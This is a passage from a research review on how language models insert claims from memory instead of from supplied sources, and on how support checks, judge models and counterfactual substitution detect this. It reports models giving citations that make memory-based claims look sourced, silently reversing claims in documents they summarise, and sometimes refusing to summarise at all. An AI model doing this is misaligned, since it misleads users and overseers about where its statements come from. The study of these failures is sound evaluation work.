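The twelvefold difference between early and late entities shrinks to about twofold among entities that appear in the summary. Repeated names may explain part of the remaining difference. If the researchers altered only the first mention of a name, as one of their descriptions suggests, GPT-4o could have found the true name later in the text. For hard alterations, they checked this by excluding entities that appeared more than once, which lowered the rate for the first quarter from 4.39% to 1.67%. Among the remaining entities that GPT-4o mentioned, the rates for the first and last quarters were almost equal, at about 7%.

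GPT-4o restored more entities after soft alterations (5.35%) than after hard ones (2.11%), and the gap was wider when it was rephrasing (10.47% and 2.28%). The soft method can replace a name of several words with a single word, which may look like a mistake that needs fixing.

For one set of questions, models had to use the text to choose between the original entity and the altered one. With hard alterations, GPT-4o chose the altered entity 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 76%. The original was always option A, so a preference for the first option could have affected these results.

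### Tests of newer models

The models in *Harmful Factuality* are several generations old. Jeripity Venkata tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence asserting a false answer. Claude followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time.

The models followed the false sentence less often when they had already answered from memory. In a second test, each model answered the question and then saw the false sentence, introduced by the words "New source disagrees". Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Some search agents are in a similar position because they write down a hypothesis before opening the data. But the introductory words may have led the models to judge which source was right, and the models were not asked what the new source said.

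Well-known facts were harder to override in the second test. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, but only 53.8% of those about the most-viewed. The link between smoking and lung cancer is very well known, so an agent might be especially likely to state it even when a table contradicts it.

Jeripity Venkata also offers an explanation for two earlier results that appear to conflict. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored an altered passage about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed a contradictory passage about 96% of the time. Longpre's team swapped names inside existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, while Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer. The same difference could explain why GPT-4o corrected soft alterations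 more often than hard ones.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) includes a test that more closely resembles the patient table. Models had to compare or combine values from real data tables in which one or two cells had been overwritten. They sometimes used the value they remembered instead of the one in the table. Giving them tools corrected most of these errors, although some remained for country populations. The test was small, with 20 scored claims in each of its two parts.

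*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim models generally accept and the other made a conflicting claim. Models summarised both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised the conflicting documents faithfully only 66.7% of the time, 32.3 percentage points less often than the documents with the accepted claims.

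That gap does not measure how often models make true but unsupported claims. Many of the documents contain dangerous health advice or social prejudice, which developers train models not to repeat. On the safety-related documents, Claude refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Of these two responses, only a silent reversal adds an unsupported claim, which is true whenever the document is false. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases after one stage of its training. The effect largely disappeared on political, moral and other questions where models had no confident belief.

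The judge model can also affect the size of these results. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared sentences that models wrote from true, false and invented data. When DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the sentences, the apparent effect of conflict between the data and the model's memory was three to four times as large.

### Inside the model

In *ParamMute*, Huang and colleagues looked for signs of memory inside Llama-3-8B by measuring what share of each feed-forward layer's neurons had an activation above zero. This share was higher in a group of layers from the middle of the network onwards when the model's answer contradicted the supplied document.

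To test whether these layers helped cause the unfaithful answers, the researchers switched off the eight with the largest difference. The unfaithful answers became less probable, and the share of answers that matched the model's memory fell from an average of 10.9% to 6.3% across six sets of questions. Training the model to prefer the document, without switching off any layers, lowered this share to 7.0%. Combining the two methods lowered it to 6.2%, barely better than switching off the layers alone. Switching off ten or more layers made the model much worse at using the document.

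In those six sets, the model's remembered answers were false and the documents were correct. Huang and colleagues also used ConFiQA, a benchmark with false documents, where a remembered answer can be true. On its simplest questions, the unmodified model gave the remembered answer 38.5% of the time, and the combined method reduced this to 3.7%. The same intervention can therefore suppress both true and false memories.

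In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined post-rationalisation by studying what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence.

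In their example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital. Early layers connect "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activations at the second "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most influential. A citation may therefore appear because the names match, whether or not the model took its answer from the document.

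Another experiment suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate. When van Dort and Heuss made the components that encouraged citation 20% stronger, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed. But they did not trace how the model produced the answers, so they could not show that it had recalled them. They also studied only one small model, mainly with single documents.

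*FACTUM* (2026) attributes false citations to a breakdown in how the model uses its internal mechanisms, including the layers that read the context and those that recall facts. It argues that relying too much on memory is only part of the explanation.

### Model size and training

Larger models know more, so they have more opportunities to correct a source. In *Harmful Factuality*, the rate of restored entities in summaries with soft alterations rose from 1.88% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 4.78% for one with 8 billion. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, the gap between accepted and conflicting documents was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points with 70 billion.

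Other results fit this pattern less well. With hard alterations, the Llama models in *Harmful Factuality* differed much less, at 1.52% and 1.86%. The compact reasoning model o4-mini had the highest rate for soft alterations in summaries, 7.65%, although Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as more resistant to the problem. Larger models can also be better at recognising missing evidence. In *FaithEval*, Llama-3.1-70B scored 10.3 points higher than the smaller version on passages without the answer. Greater size thus seems to make models more likely to correct a source that contradicts what they learned in training, but not necessarily more likely to supply missing information.

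Training also matters. Zahraei and colleagues showed this by testing the same models at successive stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. For Tulu-3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points after the first stage and 31.2 after the second. The researchers propose that the rejected answers include faithful summaries of harmful claims, which teaches the model to avoid such summaries. But safety examples can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also developed when the researchers removed the safety data from training. In that test, the first stage added 8.7 points and the second added 11.5.

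Rewarding correct answers does not teach a model to use its sources, because a correct answer from memory receives the same reward as one from a document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared three search agents trained this way with the model they were built from. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful, and the extra training did not reduce the rate.

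### Instructions and reasoning

A simple instruction can reduce models' reliance on memory. Li and colleagues told models to use only the text and not their "interior knowledge", which roughly halved the rate at which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 restored true entities after soft alterations. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all five models followed a false sentence almost every time when instructed to answer only from the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when instructed to use their own knowledge.

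Instructions are less effective on harder tasks. On the simplest ConFiQA questions, the best prompt in *ParamMute* reduced the share of remembered answers from 38.5% to 13.7%. The share fell from 25.0% to 17.2% on questions that required several reasoning steps, and only from 13.5% to 12.6% when several facts conflicted with memory. The same prompt also made the model worse at using accurate documents. On the HotpotQA questions, the share of answers that matched the document fell from 60.3% to 47.8%.

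Even when told to use only the source, models can fail to do so if it contradicts basic knowledge. Ming and colleagues gave models multiple-choice science questions with passages that supported a false answer, such as that wood floats because it is magnetic, and told them to use only the passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage, but when given one, it chose the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. Zahraei and colleagues likewise found that prompts did not eliminate the effect in newer models.

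Asking a model to reason step by step has mixed results. In *FaithEval*, it helped models recognise when a passage lacked the answer or gave conflicting answers. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, it widened the gap for Llama-3.1-70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised only 10.3% of the conflicting documents faithfully when it reasoned first, often because it treated them as parody or thought experiments. Reasoning might therefore help an agent notice that the patient table has no column for years of smoking, but make it more likely to "correct" a table that had smokers and non-smokers swapped.

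Extra reasoning did not remove the advantage of familiar material in *MemoReason* either. GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points more accurate on real documents than on fictitious ones at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points more accurate at high effort. Both gaps were significant, but the difference between them was not.

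## How can such claims be found by checking the output against the inputs?

A true but unsupported claim fails a check against the inputs but passes a check against the world, so finding one requires both checks. The procedure starts by splitting the output into single claims and rewriting each to make sense on its own. A person or a judge model then decides whether the inputs establish the claim and, separately, whether it is true. Together, the two verdicts classify each claim as faithful or unfaithful and as factual or false.

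### A worked example

Suppose an agent with the 40-patient table writes this report:

"Three of the 20 patients recorded as smokers have lung cancer. Patient 212, who does not smoke, also has lung cancer. The risk rises with the number of years a person has smoked. It returns to normal within a month of quitting."

As before, Patient 212 is a smoker whom a clerk recorded as a non-smoker. The four sentences contain five claims because the second contains two.

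| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Do the inputs establish it? | Is it true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the 20 patients recorded as smokers have lung cancer. | Yes | Yes | Faithful and factual |
| Patient 212 has lung cancer. | Yes | Yes | Faithful and factual |
| Patient 212 does not smoke. | Yes | No | Faithful but false |
| A person's risk of lung cancer rises with the number of years they have smoked. | No | Yes | Unfaithful but factual |
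| A smoker's risk of lung cancer falls to a non-smoker's within a month of quitting. | No | No | Unfaithful and false |

Splitting a sentence into claims matters because it can mix supported and unsupported ones. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary stating that airlines blame weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The source interview doesn't support one of the sentence's four claims, because the expert accepts that airlines can't control the weather.

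Rewriting a claim can change its meaning. "The risk rises" needs to become "the risk of lung cancer rises", but adding "among these patients" would turn a well-known fact into a claim that nobody can verify, since the table doesn't record how long anyone smoked. It is safest to use the same wording in both checks, adding only "According to the inputs" at the start for the support check.

The truth check may need several sources. A medical reference can settle the last two claims, but only patient 212's records can show that the clerk made a mistake. Sometimes no source settles the matter, so *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), which checks single claims against either an image or world knowledge, lets its judge answer "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown". In a truth check, the "unknown" label keeps unverified claims from counting as true.

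### What each check misses

A support check alone rejects the last two claims in the table without distinguishing between them. A truth check alone, like FActScore, passes the claim about years of smoking along with the two true claims that the table supports. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a judge prompt that explicitly allows such additions: "Additional correct details not in the reference are NOT hallucinations." That rule suits open questions, where any true answer is acceptable, but it would pass the smoking report's fourth claim.

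Scoring a model separately for grounding and knowledge doesn't identify these claims either. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could respond using only the documents supplied, and whether they could answer factual questions without any documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the first test and 30.7% on the second. The scores show that the two abilities differ, but the tests use different questions, so no single claim is checked for both grounding and factual accuracy.

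*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates systems that retrieve passages and then answer from them, checking claims both for correctness and for support in those passages. According to *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025), the tool uses a language model to split both the response and a reference answer into claims, then tests which text entails which claims. One of its measures, "self-knowledge", counts claims in the response that are correct but absent from the retrieved passages.

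"Correct" here means that the reference answer supports the claim. If the reference answer for the smoking task described only the table, the true claim about years of smoking would count as incorrect, just like the false one about quitting. Self-knowledge therefore measures remembered facts that help a model reach the reference answer, but leaves out true additions that go beyond it. Finding those additions requires checking claims against a broader source than the reference answer.

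### Tools for the support check

The tool that uses the least compute is an entailment classifier, a small model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. One example is *MiniCheck*, whose main version has 770 million parameters. It scores each pair of document and claim, and normally accepts the claim if the score is above 0.5.

Part of the classifier's training data came from a method that started with a claim and built documents around it. For each fact in the claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that established the fact only when combined, and then a document containing all of these sentences. GPT-4 also wrote versions of the document with one sentence left out, which usually no longer supported the claim. Because the same claim was labeled supported with some documents and unsupported with others, the classifier could not do well on these examples just by learning which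 claims are true.

On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten human-labelled datasets, *MiniCheck* matched GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost. It did so without splitting sentences into smaller claims. The two-check procedure still needs to split them, because a sentence can be partly true and partly supported.

Judge models are more flexible because a prompt can define what counts as support. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to filter artificial conversations about reference documents. The judge extracted every factual claim and labelled it grounded or ungrounded. *RankJudge* then discarded any conversation with an ungrounded claim outside the one turn that was meant to contain a flaw. The labels did not need to separate true additions from inventions, because both would have spoiled the test equally.

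In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and required a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines for every claim. The judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and rated the claim on a finer scale: full support, partial support, no support or contradiction. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%.

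Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the guidelines. When the researchers looked for better quotations in the sections the model had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The support check has to cover all the inputs, because checking each claim only against the passage the agent cites would have wrongly classed about half of Claude's claims as unsupported.

### How accurate are the judges?

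Do Rosario and Atef (2026), who work for CustomGPT.ai, report the most recent test in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to judge whether documents supported 495 claims from an expanded version of LLM-AggreFact. A true claim counted as unsupported if it did not follow from its document. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets, was 73.8% at low reasoning effort and 74.1% at high effort.

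At low effort, the model wrongly accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, or 14%. The paper's other counts imply that it also wrongly rejected 79 of the 297 supported claims, or 27%. The model may be capable of better results, because the prompt forbade written reasoning and no internal reasoning was reported for 407 of the claims.

Wrongly rejected claims are a serious problem for the two-check procedure. When the judge rejects a supported claim, the claim is usually true, so it passes the truth check and is counted as true but unsupported. Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 900 are supported and true, 50 are unsupported but true, and 50 are unsupported and false. With GPT-6 Astra's error rates and a perfect truth check, the procedure would report 286 true but unsupported claims, but 243 of them would be supported claims that the judge had wrongly rejected. Only 43 would be genuine. Someone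 has to reread the flagged claims against the inputs before counting them.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found the same kind of error in practice. On one set of agent outputs, the measured rate of unsupported citations was about 3% with a lenient checker and 14% to 18% with a strict one. Much of the increase came from false alarms, because the strict checkers recognised only a quarter of the citations known to be supported. When three checkers were run on the same 300 cited sentences, one accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

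Two raters can give similar average scores and still disagree on many individual cases. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two checkers judged 9,226 claims and found almost the same share supported, 51% and 52%, but they disagreed on about a quarter of the claims. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's scores with those of human raters for how well a university policy assistant's answers were grounded, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages were 1.67 for GPT-5.4 and 1.63 for the people, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

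The choice of judge can change which model looks better. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) measured how often two models added claims to what they were given. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the rate was 0.25 for Haiku's own answers and 0.26 for a Llama model's. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, the rate was 0.56 for Haiku and 0.41 for Llama. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it also found added claims less often than Sonnet did in Llama's answers.

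The same small study tried RAGAS, a standard faithfulness metric, on 20 answers that the study's author had labelled by hand. RAGAS matched the author's labels on 15 answers, and the study's own judge matched them on 19. RAGAS marked arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported, and did the same with the statement "I don't have that information". A metric that rejects such arithmetic would penalise an agent for working out a percentage from the patient table.

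### When the judge already knows the answer

Judge models have also learned about smoking in training. If a judge accepts the claim about years of smoking because it matches what the judge learned in training, and rejects only the false claim about quitting, it will miss the true but unsupported claims that the procedure is meant to find.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias most directly in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether one sentence followed from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion no longer followed. Separately, they asked each model whether the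 conclusion was true, false or unknown.

The models wrongly accepted a conclusion about twice as often if they already classed it as true (1.9 times as often for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). This is close to a comparison of true and false unsupported claims, but the other conclusions included both those classed as false and those the model could not classify. About 10% of the altered sentences the researchers inspected still supported the conclusion, so some answers counted as errors were correct.

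McKenna and colleagues found that the bias had a large effect on the original sentence pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when its prior judgment of the conclusion favored the right answer and 10.8 when it favored the wrong one. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge changed the results little.

Replacing the names with labels such as "location X" worked better. On the cases where belief misled the model, it raised LLaMA's score from 8.1 to 34.4 and GPT-3.5's from 10.8 to 18.8. In the patient table, "smoking" could become "exposure X" and "lung cancer" could become "disease Y", which would give a judge no reason to expect the risk of disease Y to rise with years of exposure X. But masking also lowered GPT-3.5's score from 85.0 to 67.1 on the cases where its beliefs had helped, so it may cause other mistakes.

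*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a different remedy: using only premises that the model classifies as true. A true conclusion is then more likely to follow from the premise, so the bias does less harm on average. This remedy would not help with the smoking report, where the table is real and the claim about years of smoking is true but doesn't follow from the table.

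Newer models may have less of this bias. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judge models to grade answers against a reference that was sometimes deliberately wrong. On science questions with a random wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A more forceful instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

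This test involved grading answers against a short reference instead of a body of evidence. The judges' most common mistake was rejecting a false answer that matched the reference. The relevant mistake here is the opposite: a biased support judge would accept a true claim that the inputs don't establish.

Other researchers have removed evidence to see whether a model's verdict changes. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models check claims against documents and cite the relevant sentences. They then deleted those sentences and repeated the check up to four times. A model that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information".

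On claims checked against Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept 25% and 2%. After the first deletion, the models could have based some verdicts on other sentences that also supported the claim, so the figures after the fourth deletion are better evidence of reliance on memory.

Deng and colleagues also trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained only on claims with their evidence, and the other was also trained to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. With the evidence present, their accuracy was almost the same, at 96.2% and 95.7%. After the first deletion, the version trained only with evidence kept 89% of its accuracy, and the other kept 1%. The failure of the evidence-only version is unsurprising, because its training included no examples with missing evidence,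 but an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, replaced all the relevant evidence for 300 real-world claims with passages about other claims. Single judges and a procedure with several cooperating models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. With the evidence present, a judge with 27 billion parameters got fewer claims right than one with 9 billion (156 versus 186), mainly because the larger model declined to decide more often.

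*JuryProbe* (2026) gives an error rate only for false additions. Its judges, given a reference text, accepted 42 (14%) of 300 claims to which the researchers had added falsehoods that the text didn't mention. A panel without the text rejected many of those 42, probably because it was judging whether the claims were true instead of looking for a conflict with the text. The study had no matching set of true additions, which such a panel would have had no reason to reject.

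The evidence on current models is thin because none of these experiments measured how often a 2026 frontier model accepts true unsupported claims compared with similar false ones. A direct test could pair "risk rises with years of smoking" with "risk falls with years of smoking", give a judge model the same table for both, and repeat this across many topics. Until someone runs such a test, a count of true but unsupported claims that relies on one judge model could be too low by an unknown amount, even after a person has removed the false alarms.

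### Checking an agent step by step

Checking only the final report can miss where an unsupported claim entered an agent's work. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a set of 190 runs by search agents with more than 1,800 labelled steps. The steps are reasoning, searches, retrieved evidence and answers. Each reasoning step gets a grounding label *G*, which is 1 if the retrieved evidence supports its factual content and 0 if it doesn't.

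If an agent wrote "risk rises with years of smoking" from memory and repeated it after finding a study that supported it, the first step would get a 0 and the later one a 1.

SeekBench also scores the evidence available at each turn. Evidence gets one point if it is clear and another if it is sufficient to answer the question, so its state *E* is 0, 1 or 2. The grounding score for a run is the average of *G* over its reasoning steps, which Shao and colleagues break down by the state of the evidence:

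grounding score = Σₖ (share of steps with *E* = *k*) × (average *G* when *E* = *k*)

This separates two reasons for a low score. An agent may search badly and spend most of its steps with poor evidence, or it may find good evidence and still write things the evidence doesn't support.

Three experts labelled the runs, with an overall kappa of 0.81. Agreement with the experts' labels was 0.75 for GPT-5, 0.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.69 for GPT-4.1. This is much higher than in the policy-assistant study, but the figures cover all of SeekBench's labels together, and the researchers had dropped or merged categories on which the experts often disagreed. A correct fact from memory and an invented one also both get a 0 for grounding, so finding the correct ones takes a separate truth check.

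### Claims drawn from code

When an agent analyses data, the evidence for a claim is often a program and its output. Suppose the agent's code groups the 40 patients by the smoker column and prints lung cancer rates of 15% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers. The agent reports that "lung cancer was three times as common among the smokers, even after adjusting for age". The printed rates establish the threefold difference for these patients. Decades of medical research agree that the difference remains after adjusting for age, but the agent's output doesn't support that part of the claim because the code never used the patients' ages.

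A judge who saw only the two rates might let the sentence pass. To catch the problem, the judge also needs the code, and has to confirm that it ran, produced the reported numbers, and calculated what the claim describes from the right columns and patients. The judge also has to check that the agent took the numbers from the data instead of typing them in from memory.

Evidence on how well automatic checks do this is thin. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) compares an agent's final answer with the recorded evidence from its run. It turns each answer sentence *s* and each piece of evidence *c* into vectors, *f*(*s*) and *f*(*c*), and calculates the share of answer sentences that closely resemble at least one piece of evidence:

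support = (number of sentences *s* for which the highest cos(*f*(*s*), *f*(*c*)) is at least 0.65) ÷ (number of sentences)

The cosine similarity of two texts is higher when they use related words. Comparing texts this way takes little compute, but a sentence about smoking and lung cancer can score high against the printed results and still claim more than they show. In the paper, a judge model also reads the question, answer and recorded evidence, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the evidence supports the answer. For a data-analysis agent, the recorded evidence would have to include the code.

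Sometimes the checker can run the missing analysis. If the patient table has a column for age, an adjusted comparison might confirm the agent's claim, although four cancer cases would probably be too few. If the comparison did confirm it, the claim would follow from the table even though the agent had never tested it. A benchmark that scores data analysis therefore needs a stricter rule, which is that the code the agent ran and the output of that code must establish the claim.

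## How can one tell whether an answer came from the inputs or from memory?

An agent can report more lung cancer among the smokers in the patient table without ever opening the table. Detecting this requires a use test, because a support check only shows whether the table supports the claim. Most of the evidence on use tests comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from a few retrieved passages and often cites them.

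### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation must be correct, and the document must also have helped cause the model to make the statement.

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one retrieved document states that it is Berlin. If the model takes the answer from that document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model post-rationalises, answering from memory and then citing the document, it produces the same sentence and citation, so a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the output. If the model instead cited a document that mentions only Berlin's nightlife, a reader could find the mistake by opening the document.

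Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation by altering the documents given to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. They gave the model real users' questions and five Wikipedia passages to answer from. They then took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase gave no information about the question, so a model that cited passages for their content would not have cited the altered passage because of it.

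Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that models post-rationalise up to 57% of citations. But that figure measures how often a citation followed planted text in one condition, not how often citations are unfaithful in normal use. The experiment also tested the citation, not the answer. The passage that originally supported the claim was still available, so the model could have read the answer there and then cited the wrong passage. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited both the right passage and the altered one. The researchers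 tested one model on one set of questions and did not run a control without the planted phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan added that control in the study that found about one in seven of search agents' citations to be unfaithful. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

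The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. The researchers chose these passages because the model cited them, so without planting, all of them had a citation in the answer. After planting, 79% to 90% had a citation somewhere in the new answer, which is therefore not by itself evidence of post-rationalisation. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the planted claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the planted phrase, so their 55% may not contain the same error, but they had no control to rule it out.

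Even with a control, the result is open to interpretation, because a model that cites a passage containing the words of a claim could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it occurred.

### Changing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test the source of the answer itself. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, has five steps:

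1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. A program finds a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips any value that also appears in the question, where the model could still read it.
3. The program replaces the value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question from the altered passages.
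5. If the new answer gives the false value, the program labels the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, the label is memory. If it gives neither, the program discards the case.

For example, one question is when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The program changes the starting year in the passages from 1037 to 1866. When asked again, the model Qwen2.5-7B still writes that the empire began in 1037 and cites two of the altered passages, so the program labels the claim as coming from memory. When the program changes the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answers "June 29, 1967", which is false but faithful to the altered passages.

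The repeated answer about the Seljuk Empire is an unfaithful but factual hallucination, because 1037 is the right year but the altered passages contradict it. A support check should now reject the claim, although it should have passed it before the substitution.

Substitution is useful for claims that the inputs support, such as the number of smokers with lung cancer. It can't test the claim about years of smoking, because the patient table has no such value to replace, but checking whether the inputs support that claim is enough. Researchers have also altered scientific datasets in this way, while some studies of search agents remove evidence or trace facts back to the agent's queries.

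### How often models answered from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested six open models on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The table shows how many claims came from memory and how often the models cited a passage for claims of each kind. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
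|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more often, although the differences among the three largest are uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size, so the model family matters too.

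A citation is weak evidence of where a claim came from. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the passages. A reader who checked one of these citations in the experiment would find a different value in the passage, but in normal use the passage would usually support the claim, and the reader would have no reason to suspect that it came from memory.

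The rates also depend on how far the program moved each date. The standard change was 18 to 40 years.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date that is off by more than a century may simply be using good judgement. The Seljuk example is extreme because the program treats only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and multiplies other numbers by a factor, which moved the founding of the empire by 829 years. Abbas and colleagues think the smallest change comes closest to testing where claims come from.

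Qwen2.5-7B also relied on memory more often when the prompt contained example answers. It did so for 12.6% of claims with four examples and 5.4% with none. The number of passages made no clear difference.

The method covers only some claims. About 70% of ASQA answers contained a number that the program could replace, but only 17% to 22% did in two other question sets, one answered with long explanations and the other with lists. The program also discarded about a fifth of the ASQA cases because the new answer gave neither the original number nor its replacement.

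### Missed copies and objections

An earlier version of the program replaced values in the passages' text but not in their titles. For example, it changed 2016 to 2029 in a passage still titled "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the program labelled the claim as coming from memory. The researchers discovered the problem when human annotators, who could not see the program's labels, disagreed with 18 of the 97 labels. The unchanged titles accounted for 15 of those disagreements.

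The corrected program also changes titles and excludes values that appear in the question. On ASQA, these corrections lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the questions whose answers are lists, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Anyone who alters data for an agent would also have to look for copies in places such as file names, chart labels and the agent's own notes.

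Qwen2.5-14B often gave responses that the labels did not cover. One question was when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, and the altered passages gave the year as 2029. The model answered 2029 but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error.

Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as an objection if it gave both the false and original values and questioned the source. Qwen2.5-14B objected in 140 of its records (25.7%), Llama-3.1-8B in five, Qwen2.5-7B in one and the smaller models in none. Qwen2.5-14B still objected in 7.9% of records when the program moved dates by only 2 to 5 years, so implausible dates were not the only cause.

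The researchers labelled these claims as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise Qwen2.5-14B's rate of memory use from 13.3% to 20.0%. Human annotators tended to attribute them to memory instead. Three people judged 120 of the model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the program's label 83% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program chose the passages and the people chose memory, and 15 of those 18 answers contained an objection.

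An objection is more useful to a researcher with a faulty patient table than either of the other responses, because she learns from it what the table contains and why she should check it.

### Can a support check reveal the source?

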